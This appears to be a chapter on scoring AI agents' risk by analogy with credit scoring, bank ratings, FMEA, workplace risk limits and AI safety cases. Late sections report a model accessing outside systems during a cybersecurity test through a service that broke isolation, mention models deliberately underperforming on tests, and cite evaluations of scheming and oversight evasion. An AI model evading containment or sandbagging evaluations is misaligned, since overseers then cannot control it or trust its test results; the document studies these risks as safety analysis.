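Lenders apply policy rules before or after calculating the score, and these rules work like the screens described earlier. An applicant who is too young to sign a contract, or whose identity the lender cannot verify, gets no loan even with the maximum score of 630.

The identity rule has a statistical reason as well as a legal one. A score is reliable only if the information in the application is true. If a fraudster applies in someone else's name, the points describe the victim, so a higher score doesn't help predict whether the fraudster will repay. Agents' records need the same check. An operator should not give P credit for a clean log that P could have edited or that belongs to a different agent.

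Policy rules also cover cases that the data cannot. If a lender has always rejected a certain kind of applicant, it has no outcomes to use in estimating their points. An operator has the same problem when it considers granting a permission that no agent has held before.

### Credit limits

An applicant who passes still doesn't get as much credit as they want. Lenders calculate the expected loss on a loan as

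$$\mathrm{EL} = \mathrm{PD} \times \mathrm{LGD} \times \mathrm{EAD}$$

PD is the probability of default. EAD, the exposure at default, is the amount the borrower will owe when they default, and LGD, the loss given default, is the share of that amount the lender fails to recover. Multiplying the three gives the product of probability and harm from the previous section, with the harm split into EAD and LGD.

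Suppose the lender expects to lose 80% of whatever a defaulting borrower owes. For an applicant with 600 points who owes \$5,000 at default, the expected loss is 0.030 × 0.8 × \$5,000, or about \$121. An applicant with 630 points has a default probability of 1.1%, so the lender could lend that person about \$13,900 for the same expected loss. The lender can therefore give applicants with better records higher limits, roughly doubling the limit for every 20 points. If the applicant with 630 points owed \$50,000, the expected loss would be about \$437, more than three times the expected loss on the first applicant's \$5,000.

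Exposure on a credit card is usually more than the current balance, since people in financial trouble tend to use more of their available credit before they default. If a borrower owes \$1,000 on a card with a \$5,000 limit, and the lender expects them to use half of the remaining \$4,000, the exposure is \$3,000. For an agent, the operator should probably assume that the full limit will be used. P might normally make payments of \$200, but an attacker who took control of it would have no reason to keep to that amount.

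Some limits apply regardless of the borrower's record. American national banks generally may not lend more than 15% of their capital and surplus to one borrower, plus another 10% if readily marketable collateral fully secures the extra amount. The limit is meant to prevent one default from bringing down the bank. A small firm might refuse to let P risk \$5 million for the same reason, however low P's failure rate.

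### Compensating factors with a ceiling

American mortgage rules contain a compromise between letting strengths offset weaknesses freely and setting a fixed limit. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures lenders against default on home loans. When a person rather than an automated system assesses the application, the FHA limits the share of gross monthly income that may go to housing costs and the share that may go to all debt payments together. It raises these limits for borrowers with specified strengths, called compensating factors, such as savings that cover several months of mortgage payments or a new housing payment only slightly above the old one. The table shows the limits that took effect in 2014 for borrowers with a credit score of at least 580.

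| Compensating factors | Housing costs | All debt payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 43% |
| One | 37% | 47% |
| Two or more | 40% | 50% |

For a borrower earning \$6,000 a month, one factor raises the limit on all debt payments from \$2,580 to \$2,820, a second raises it to \$3,000, and a third does not raise it further. Borrowers with scores below 580 had to stay within the limits in the first row, whatever their savings. A separate provision allowed people with no discretionary debt 40% on both measures. The FHA's rules are now part of Handbook 4000.1, which its parent department, HUD, amends regularly, so the current figures may differ.

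AEGIS limits compensation in a similar way, by deducting at most 10 points for a good history. The FHA's version has the advantage of telling the lender exactly which evidence counts and how much it counts. An operator could likewise set P's total payment limit at \$5,000, raise it to \$10,000 after a long clean record, and raise it to \$15,000, but no higher, if the bank can also reverse every payment for a day. Reversibility would be a stronger reason to raise the limit than the clean record, because it reduces the loss when P fails.

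### How supervisors rate banks

Bank supervision is a closer parallel to composite risk scoring, because supervisors combine several ratings into a decision about what a bank may do. Under the CAMELS system, named for the initials of its components, American examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They then give the bank a composite rating on the same scale.

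Examiners choose the composite by judgement, not by averaging the components, and can give some components more weight than others, depending on the bank. A composite of 2 generally requires that no component be worse than 3, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), so better ratings elsewhere can offset a single 3 but usually not a 4. For example, five ratings of 1 and one of 4 average 1.5, but a bank with those ratings would not normally get a 2.

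Examiners have also given management "special consideration" when choosing the composite. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which coordinates the supervisors, proposed ending this practice in the Federal Register (2026). The agencies' analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025 found that management had the most influence on the composite, particularly in recent years. Under the proposal, weak risk management would generally justify a management rating of 3 or worse only if it resulted in material financial risk. The council also asked whether examiners should have to give extra justification when one component drives the composite.

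Supporters of the change argue that examiners had been marking banks down for paperwork that had little to do with their soundness. Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, objects that less scrutiny of management would cause supervisors to miss clear signs of future trouble. The council itself concedes that banks might neglect practices that no longer affect their ratings, and cites research that found the existing ratings more informative about bank failures than balance sheets alone.

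In December 2026, FFIEC (2026) announced final revisions to the CAMELS rating system and recommended that its member agencies adopt them. The revisions keep the basic structure but focus the ratings on material risks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, will apply the old system until it adopts the changes itself, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

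### One deficient component

The Federal Reserve had already relaxed a much stricter rule for the largest banks. It rates their holding companies on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Each component gets one of four ratings: "broadly meets expectations", "conditionally meets expectations", "deficient-1" or "deficient-2". Until recently, a firm with even one deficient rating of either kind lost its "well managed" status, and that loss restricts a firm's acquisitions and new activities. Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) note that Randal Quarles, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, called this the "ascetic principle".

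In November 2025, the Board voted six to one to let a firm with a single deficient-1 rating count as well managed. Two such ratings, or one deficient-2, still disqualify it. The rule took effect in January 2026.

Michelle Bowman, the Board's vice chair for supervision, argued that ratings should reflect overall soundness, "not just isolated deficiencies in a single component" (Federal Reserve, 2025). The Board added in its Federal Register notice that its other rating systems do not let one component decide the outcome. It also noted that in mid-2025, firms that were not well managed had an average capital ratio about 3 percentage points higher than well-managed firms did. The Board saw this as a sign that the old rule might be out of line with firms' real strength, but it could equally mean that the governance rating reflected problems that capital ratios do not measure.

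Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the change, gives the example of a firm that is deficient-1 in governance and only conditionally meets expectations on capital, but still counts as well managed (*Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework by Governor Michael S. Barr*, 2025). By the Board's definitions, that firm would have material weaknesses in its capital position or planning, and deficiencies in governance that put its future soundness at significant risk. Barr would have preferred a composite rating, which would let supervisors judge the firm as a whole. The Board replied that none of the comments it received supported one. In a later speech (Federal Reserve, 2025), Barr compared the change to grade inflation.

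Barr's example is not unusual under the rule. Three components with four possible ratings give 64 combinations, of which the old rule accepted 8 and the new one accepts 20. Both non-deficient components broadly meet expectations in only 3 of the 12 added combinations. In the other 9, the firm has at least one further weakness. These counts don't measure how many real firms are in each group, but they show that the rule allows a deficiency without offsetting strength elsewhere, as long as no other component is deficient.

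Several commenters on the proposal pointed out that the parent company of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, would have counted as well managed under the new rule. The Board answered that the bank's failure involved wider problems of risk management and supervision. That is true, but it doesn't explain why a firm in that condition should count as well managed.

The direct effect of the change may be small. In the third quarter of 2025, 17 of 36 large firms were not well managed, but only three of them failed solely because of the holding company's ratings. The other 14 had unsatisfactory ratings for their banks or American operations, with or without unsatisfactory holding company ratings. If the three had passed, the share of well-managed firms would have risen from 53% to 61%. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reports a share of roughly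 80% among banks with more than \$100 billion in assets by June 2026. Better component ratings, or differences in which firms each figure covers, presumably account for much of the rise.

An operator should be careful about copying the new rule, because if access were one of three components, P could be rated deficient-1 for access and still pass because of its conduct. The Federal Reserve handles exposure separately. A bank's size is not one of the three rated components, and most of the largest firms face extra requirements however well they are managed.

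### Credit ratings for agents

Some recent proposals apply credit ratings to agents directly. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), an early draft of a standard for communication between agents, invites credit bureaus to become trust providers. These providers would collect evidence about agents' conduct and issue signed scores from 0 to 1. Each company that dealt with an agent would decide which providers to trust. The providers would keep their formulas private, as credit-scoring companies do.

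The draft recommends against a linear average, because it lets a high score on any dimension make up for a low score on another. A low result for provenance (where the agent comes from) or attestation (technical evidence of how it ran) should dominate the score, however well the agent does elsewhere. Identity also limits access, separately from the trust score. Without an extra certificate, an agent whose owner merely asserts its identity may only search documents and knowledge bases, even if its trust score is 0.85. Agents with a verified identity are eligible for financial transactions.

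These rules resemble a lender's identity check more than a credit limit. None of the five dimensions in Hood's catalogue measures how much an agent could lose, and verifying who owns P does not reduce the losses its mistakes cause. A private formula is also harder to accept here than in lending, because a lender can compare a credit score with defaults among its own customers. A company that sees a score of 0.78 has few failures to check it against, and the draft does not tie the number to any failure rate.

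### Insurance for agents

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Agentic Risk Standard, which sets out how to hold payments, post collateral and settle claims when an agent handles a user's money. An underwriter estimates the risk of a task and offers to cover possible losses for a premium. It may also require the agent's provider to put up collateral, which the provider forfeits if the agent fails.

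If $\hat p$ is the estimated probability of failure, $M$ the money at risk, $\sigma$ the share that collateral covers and $\lambda$ a margin for costs and profit, the premium is

$$\Pi = \hat p\,(1-\sigma)\,M\,(1+\lambda)$$

This is close to the formula for expected loss on a loan, with the uncollateralised share in place of the loss given default. In one of their examples, a user wants to exchange \$10 for Canadian dollars, and the underwriter asks for \$1 of collateral and a premium of 20 cents. With no margin for the underwriter, that premium would be fair if the agent failed about once in 45 attempts.

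The collateral share rises with the estimated risk along an S-shaped curve. Suppose it reaches 50% at a failure probability of 5%, with a steepness of 100 in the formula. For a task that puts \$10,000 at risk, with no margin, the terms are as follows.

| Estimated failure probability | Collateral | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | \$180 | \$98 |
| 5% | \$5,000 | \$250 |
| 10% | \$9,933 | \$7 |

The riskiest agent pays the lowest premium because its provider has put up nearly all the money in advance. An agent with a poor record can still get access, but its provider must be able to pay for the consequences. The provider's capital offsets the poor record, rather than the agent's good results in other areas.

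The premium should also reward good behaviour, since halving the failure probability roughly halves the premium when collateral is small. In practice, this depends on how accurately the underwriter can judge agents. Hua and colleagues model its errors with a false-positive rate $f_p$ and a false-negative rate $f_n$:

$$\hat p = p\,(1-f_n) + (1-p)\,f_p$$

If P fails once in 10,000 tasks and the underwriter makes no errors, the premium for \$5 million of cover is about \$500 a task. If the underwriter's false-positive rate is 1% and its false-negative rate is 10%, the premium is about \$49,500. If P then becomes fifty times more reliable, failing once in 500,000 tasks, the premium falls by less than 1%, to about \$49,100, because almost all of it pays for false alarms. An underwriter with enough claims data could correct for this, but for rare failures it would be as short of data as anyone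 else.

Users have trouble judging rare failures too. In Hua and colleagues' simulation, each user looks at 100 past transactions by default and buys cover if the expected loss seems high enough. With an agent like P, 99% of users would see no failures. Apart from the random error that the simulation adds to their estimates, those users would see no reason to insure against a \$5 million loss. The simulation tests how the mechanism works and is not meant to match real failure rates.

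If the provider refuses to post collateral, the user can accept the whole risk and let the agent proceed anyway. This is reasonable for someone exchanging \$10 of their own money. But an employee who used the override to let P move a company's money would remove the one safeguard that did not depend on P's conduct. The standard also deals mainly with monetary losses, so it offers little help with an agent that could publish patients' records.

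### Agents are not like borrowers

Lenders can rely on a borrower's record because someone who defaults can't easily start again with a new name and a clean file. An operator, however, can delete an AI agent and register a copy. Under Hood's draft, new agents should start with a score between 0.40 and 0.60, so an agent whose misconduct has lowered its score to 0.30 would get a higher score if it were registered again as new. Trust providers could prevent this by attaching the agent's record to its owner's identifier, which the draft also includes.

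Updates to an agent cause the opposite problem, because the agent may keep a good record that it no longer deserves. Hood recommends that a score be no more than 30 seconds old when an agent makes a purchase, but this limits only the time since the provider calculated the score. If the owner replaced the model a minute ago, a new score could still be based entirely on the old model's conduct.

The one real advantage of copying is that evidence builds up faster. P would need just over four years to do the 1.5 million tasks, while 1,000 copies working at the same rate would need a day and a half. But the copies would all have worked in the same conditions, so their record would be weak evidence of how they would handle next month's attacks or a change in the bank's software.

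The copies may also fail together. If $N$ agents each fail with probability $p$, and any two failures have correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

$$\sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(N-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

If 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failure and fail independently, the average number of failures is 10 and the standard deviation is about 3. If the correlation between any two agents' failures is 0.1, the average is still 10 but the standard deviation is about 32. Borrowers' defaults are correlated too, especially in a recession, but borrowers do not all share the same faults. A malicious message that works on one copy of P will probably work on most of the others.

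The expected loss per agent is the same in both cases, so an underwriter who prices each task separately will charge the same premium and may be unable to pay the claims. American lending limits deal with a similar risk by combining loans to borrowers who depend on the same source of repayment. An operator can likewise treat all agents built on the same model as one borrower. A limit of \$5,000 per agent would still allow 1,000 copies of P to lose \$5 million at once.

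## What safety engineers let designs offset

Engineers who design cars, chemical plants and medical treatments also have to decide how far good protection can make up for a serious hazard. Some of their methods express the answer as a number, some set limits, and others require a written argument.

### The risk priority number

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a procedure for listing the ways a product or process could go wrong and deciding which to fix first. It dates from 1949 and reached the car industry through Ford in the 1970s. A team rates each failure from 1 to 10 on the severity of its effect ($S$), how often its cause occurs ($O$) and how hard it is to detect in time ($D$), with 10 the worst on each. The traditional risk priority number (RPN) is the product:

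$$\mathrm{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

A failure that could kill someone but is rare and easy to detect might have ratings of 10, 2 and 2, for an RPN of 40. A minor failure with ratings of 4, 5 and 5 has an RPN of 100. A company that acts only on RPNs of 100 or more would fix the minor failure but not the potentially lethal one.

The risk priority number (RPN) used in failure mode and effects analysis is the product of three ratings: severity, occurrence and detection. It ranks failures in the same order as an equally weighted geometric mean of those ratings, so good ratings for occurrence and detection can offset the worst possible severity rating.

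Multiplying likelihood by harm gives expected harm, but these ratings are only ranks. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) objects that multiplication is not defined on ordinal scales. In *Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy*, Kornek and Bert (2024) give their hospital department's rating scale, on which an occurrence rating of 2 means once a year, 4 means once a month and 8 means every day. Going from 2 to 4 makes a failure 12 times as frequent and going from 4 to 8 makes it about 30 times as frequent, but each change doubles the risk priority number (RPN).

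The same scale can test whether the failure scored 40 should rank below the one scored 100. The failure scored 40 could cause a premature death, happens once a year and goes undetected 0.2% of the time, so it would kill one patient every 500 years on average. The failure scored 100 causes mild side effects, happens several times a month and goes undetected 2% of the time. If "several" means three, it would affect 0.72 patients a year, 360 times as many as the first. The RPN ranks the two correctly only if 360 cases of mild side effects are worse than one death.

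Car makers use a sounder calculation when they set safety requirements under the standard ISO 26262. They add ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, which works because the three scales are roughly logarithmic. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* still criticises these scales as ambiguous, particularly the exposure scale.

### A table that weighs severity first

In June 2019, the American and German car industry associations replaced their separate FMEA manuals with a joint handbook. The American association called it the first international guide to the method (AIAG, 2019). *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (VDA QMC, 2023), from the German association, lists replacing the RPN among the main changes. Teams now look up each combination of ratings in a table that gives an action priority of high, medium or low. If the priority is high, the team must improve its controls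 or explain in writing why the existing ones are adequate.

The change came about because the RPN gives severity, occurrence and detection equal weight. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, compares a life-threatening failure rated 10, 6 and 2 with one rated 2, 6 and 10 that customers would hardly notice. Both have an RPN of 120, but the first now gets a high priority and the second a low one. Companies had already been working around the problem. According to Quality Digest (2020), the earlier approach required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN.

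*Action Priority in new FMEA as factor for Resources Management* (Anackovski, Kuzmanov and Pasic, 2021) reproduces the new table. The part covering failures with a severity of 9 or 10 is shown below.

| Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
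| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Severity has the most influence on the priority, but it does not always override the other ratings, as it would under a lexicographic rule. The handbook gives a low priority to both the lethal failure rated 10, 2 and 2 and the minor one rated 4, 5 and 5, whereas the RPN ranks the minor failure higher. If the lethal failure's occurrence rating rises from 2 to 4, its priority becomes high, although its RPN of 80 is still below the minor failure's 100.

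The table lets prevention offset severity completely, because a failure whose cause practically never occurs always gets a low priority. Detection can offset severity only when the failure is rare. If P's operator rated an unauthorised payment 10 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 8 for detection, the priority would be high. Having a person check every payment might lower the detection rating to 2 and the priority to low. If attacks then raised the occurrence rating to 4, the same check would no longer keep the priority low.

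It is less clear whether the table directs attention to the right failures. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026), nine physicists rated 63 possible failures in radiotherapy. The traditional method, which selects the top quarter of RPNs and anything with a severity of 8 or more, picked 30. The new table picked only 7, all among those 30. It left out 16 of the 19 failures with a severity of at least 8, including gross failures of the planning software.

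Much of this is probably because the researchers used the lowest occurrence rating that any of the nine physicists gave, and a rating of 1 always makes the priority low. When they used the worst rating on every scale instead, the table picked 38 failures. Rangel and colleagues found the table clearer and easier to apply but did not test whether it prevents more accidents.

Some engineers still prefer to combine ratings arithmetically. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) keeps the RPN for comparing treatment workflows, though only as a "semi-quantitative surrogate". Kornek and Bert wanted something easier to adapt than a table with 1,000 cells, so they went back to a weighted sum. They weighted severity at least as heavily as occurrence, and occurrence at least as heavily as detection. An override gives a low priority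 to any failure rated 1 for severity or occurrence. With suitable weights and cut-offs, their sum treated the ratings much as the table did.

### Risks that benefits cannot justify

An FMEA compares failures with each other. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, also asks whether the activity should go ahead. Its 2001 guidance, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, divides risks into three regions.

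In the top region, a risk is unacceptable "whatever the level of benefits associated with the activity". The business must reduce the risk or stop the activity, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue. In the middle region, people may tolerate the risk for the activity's benefits if the business keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable. In the lowest region, HSE would not usually ask the business to reduce the risk further.

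HSE puts the upper limit at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for most workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. The lowest region begins at about one in a million for both groups. HSE calls these figures guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks.

Suppose each of a factory's 100 workers has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in a given year. This risk is in the middle region, where cost matters. A guard that halved the risk would save one life every 40 years on average. If analysts value preventing a death at £2 million, the guard is worth £50,000 a year. The factory would have to install it at £60,000 a year, because under British practice a business can refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. At £2 million a year, it could refuse. But if each worker's risk were 1 in 500, the factory could not keep operating at that risk just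 because reducing it was expensive.

HSE combines cost-benefit comparisons with strict limits because the comparisons alone put no upper bound on the risk a person may face. Strict limits alone tend to rely on unrealistic worst cases, which can lead to disproportionate spending.

The limits apply to risk, which already accounts for safeguards, rather than to the hazard alone. A chemical plant that could kill hundreds of people may therefore be tolerable if accidents are rare enough. For an agent, a low enough failure rate could offset dangerous access, but usefulness could not offset a risk above the limit. Composite scores that include credit for useful work, as AgentCanary's does, make these two kinds of offset harder to tell apart.

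If P's operator decided that the chance of losing \$5 million in any year must not exceed 1 in 1,000, and P performed 100,000 tasks a year, P could fail no more than once in 100 million tasks. The money P saved would not change this limit. By the rule of three, demonstrating such a low failure rate at 1,000 tasks a day would take more than 800 years without a failure, so the operator would have to limit how much P could lose.

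HSE also recognises that some consequences may be too extreme to accept, however unlikely they are. For a major industrial site, it proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Setting such limits is partly political. HSE based this one on a group of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk after improvements to be just tolerable.

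In practice, the limits for individuals rarely take effect. In 1999/2000, the annual risk of death was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, far below the limit for workers. HSE found that public concern usually plays a much larger part in deciding which risks are unacceptable. Even so, *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, describes the guidance as widely used in industry, and ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, still makes the tolerability of risk central to its own decisions.

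### Safety levels limited by the weakest requirement

Engineers control many hazards with automatic safety functions, such as a system that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for these functions. For a function that operates only occasionally, SIL 1 requires fewer than one failure in 10 demands. Each level is ten times stricter than the one before, so SIL 4 requires fewer than one in 10,000.

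A low calculated failure rate is not enough to claim a level. The standard also limits the claim according to the system's architecture, meaning how many faults it can survive and what share of its failures are either safe or caught by its own diagnostics. A third requirement, systematic capability, concerns how well the developers guarded against design mistakes, including software faults. The function can claim only the lowest level that the three support:

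$$\mathrm{SIL} = \min(\mathrm{SIL}_{\text{failure rate}},\ \mathrm{SIL}_{\text{architecture}},\ \mathrm{SIL}_{\text{design}})$$

For example, engineers might calculate that the reactor's shutdown system fails once in 5,000 demands, which is good enough for SIL 3. If the system has complex electronics and only one channel, and 85% of its failures are safe or detected, its architecture supports only SIL 1. If its design process supports SIL 2, the engineers can claim only SIL 1 for the system, the lowest of the three levels. Buying more reliable parts would not raise the claim. Adding a second channel would raise both the level the architecture supports and the claim to SIL 2.

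The separate requirements protect against errors in the calculation. A hardware failure rate depends on data and assumptions that may be too optimistic, and it does not cover programming mistakes that make both channels fail at once.

The standard does allow some compensation within a requirement. Two sufficiently independent elements that each support SIL 2 for design can together support SIL 3, because a design fault in one would not disable the other. An alternative route for the architecture lets engineers substitute good reliability data from real use for the calculated share of safe failures, but it still requires at least one backup channel for SIL 3 and two for SIL 4.

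A worst-component rule needs comparable scales, and IEC 61508 provides them by expressing each requirement as the level it supports. An agent's operator could do the same with tiers. P's access might support human approval at most, its record might support acting alone, and its unprotected log might support only blocking. The operator would then know to protect the log first.

### How a safety case works

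A standard can specify requirements like these only for systems that engineers understand well. For newer systems, developers can make a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable AI models use safety cases to explain why they believe a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

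A safety case starts with a main claim and breaks it down into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A defeater is a reason to doubt one of these steps.

P's operator might claim that P cannot lose more than \$5,000 before a person checks its work. The next table shows a simple case for that claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
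|---|---|---|
| The bank rejects any payment above \$1,000 | 500 test payments above the limit, all rejected | The limit may not apply to foreign currency |
| The bank stops P after five payments until a person checks them | Tests of the counter | The counter may reset if the system restarts |
| P has no other way to move money | An inventory of its permissions | Another program may accept instructions from P |

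The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a \$3,000 payment that went through. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. If the 500 test payments went to a copy of the bank's system with different settings, the limit might still work, but the tests would no longer be evidence that it does.

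All three claims must hold, so confidence in the main claim cannot be higher than confidence in the weakest of them. If the operator is 99% sure of each of the first two and 80% sure of the third, confidence that all three hold is between 78% and 80%. More tests of the payment limit could add at most one percentage point, while a better search for other ways to move money could add many more.

A case can also be weak because it requires many claims, even if no single claim is weak. With ten independent claims at 95% each, the chance that all of them hold is only about 60%, but the minimum is still 95%.

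### Proving inability or trustworthiness

Some arguments are alternatives, and one of them may be enough. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), describes four types of argument that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe:

- It is unable to cause one.
- Outside controls would prevent one even if the system tried.
- It is trustworthy, so it would not cause one even though it could.
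- Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect that as AI systems become more capable, developers will rely less on showing that a model is unable to do harm. A developer who can no longer show this may still be able to show that the model is trustworthy. In a composite score, this would mean that trustworthiness can completely offset dangerous capability.

A score could imitate this by taking the better of the two routes instead of the worse. If $c$ is capability risk and an agent's conduct is only as good as the worse of its non-compliance $n$ and inconsistency $g$, the score is

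$$S = \min\bigl(c,\ \max(n,g)\bigr)$$

| Agent | Capability | Worse conduct component | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 3 | 3 | Acts alone |
| Q | 20 | 60 | 20 | Acts alone |
| R | 50 | 40 | 40 | Human approval |

This favours P even more than the additive rule does. The mistake is to treat a low score as proof. Even 10,000 clean tasks would not show that P is safe enough to move \$5 million. Q's inability to alter anything is much easier to establish, because its operator can check that its permissions are read-only and try to make it change something. If the operator requires proof for either route, only Q qualifies.

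Using both kinds of argument can give more confidence than either alone. If each has a 10% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one is sound. But the two may share an assumption, such as that a log is accurate. If there is also a 5% chance that the log is wrong, the 99% falls to 94%, and a third argument based on the same log would raise it only to about 95%.

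More recent work has tried to develop individual routes in more detail. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made an inability argument against scheming, which holds that a model can't scheme unless it can get around oversight and understand its own situation. They tested these two abilities with 16 evaluations, and no model showed a concerning level of either. Because models improve, an argument like this holds only for the models tested, and developers have to repeat the tests for each new one.

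*An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sketches a trustworthiness argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Developers have trained the agent through debate, in which models argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. The case needs four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it will stay honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors.

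The fourth claim concerns what the agent could damage, so this version of trustworthiness does not completely replace limits on access. A mostly honest agent might be acceptable for research that people can check and repeat, but errors are less acceptable in P's job.

### Objections to safety cases

People who write safety cases usually want the system to go ahead, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for reasons to doubt the case. The best-known example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Those involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they let that record take the place of a proper search for hazards.

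Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2025 that companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrives soon, because competition would not leave them enough time. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law, argue for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, accepts part of the criticism. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour. These objections weaken the trustworthiness route most, since it depends on predicting what a model will do in untested situations, and they weaken a narrow claim about a payment limit less.

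### From the highest category to required safeguards

AI developers' own rules have moved from a worst-component score towards arguments of this kind. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (dated December 2023 in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*) rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. A model's overall rating was its highest category rating. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium overall because it was medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories.

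Safeguards could still lower a rating. The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI planned to test each model before and after mitigation. A model could go on sale if its rating after mitigation was medium or lower, and development could continue if that rating was high or lower. The framework thus let safeguards offset capability within a category, but a low rating in one category could not offset a high rating in another.

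The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches requirements to capability thresholds instead. A model reaches the high threshold for biology, for instance, if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft and have strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it. At the critical threshold, safeguards are also required during development. If OpenAI has not yet specified adequate ones, it must halt further development.

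A clean history does not remove these requirements. OpenAI notes that past deployments are important evidence, but that new kinds of severe risk may need significant safeguards even if the harm has never happened. The framework also covers the possibility that a model deliberately underperforms in tests. Developers should then either find a way to bring out its full ability or assume a conservative upper bound.

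Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 version, also tied safeguards to capability. Anthropic applied stricter protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not shown that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but it could not rule this out. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, which compares the companies' policies, Anthropic's policy also called for an affirmative case that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a similar report on safeguards against misalignment when a dangerous model could also carry out long tasks without direction.

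METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes conditions for halting as common in such policies. OpenAI's policy came under pressure in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a cybersecurity test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of that type while it strengthened safeguards and rewrote its rules. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach the critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI treated this as a reason for stronger safeguards, including for release, and not as a permanent ban. Such a threshold works as a veto only until the developer decides that its safeguards are good enough, so the threshold's strictness depends on who decides and on what evidence.

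### Different safeguards at each stage

Later that month, in the document that called safety cases a north star, OpenAI argued that no frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) should continue without structured safety documentation. In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes the safeguards it relies on at each stage of a model's life. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The summary below is based on a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

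| Stage | Use of the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations use it widely | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

Alignment here means that the model behaves as its developers intend, and classifiers are programs that detect and block dangerous requests or actions. OpenAI holds that during research, alignment alone cannot yet be relied on to prevent harm, so containment has to be the main safeguard. Once staff begin to use the model, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Trustworthiness then has to replace some of the containment, much as Clymer and colleagues expected.

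The approach depends on the layers failing independently, and the incident behind the August pause showed that they may not. OpenAI's models had used a single internal service both to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated and to reach the internet. Two barriers that seemed separate therefore shared a weakness, and multiplying their failure rates would have badly underestimated the chance that both would fail.

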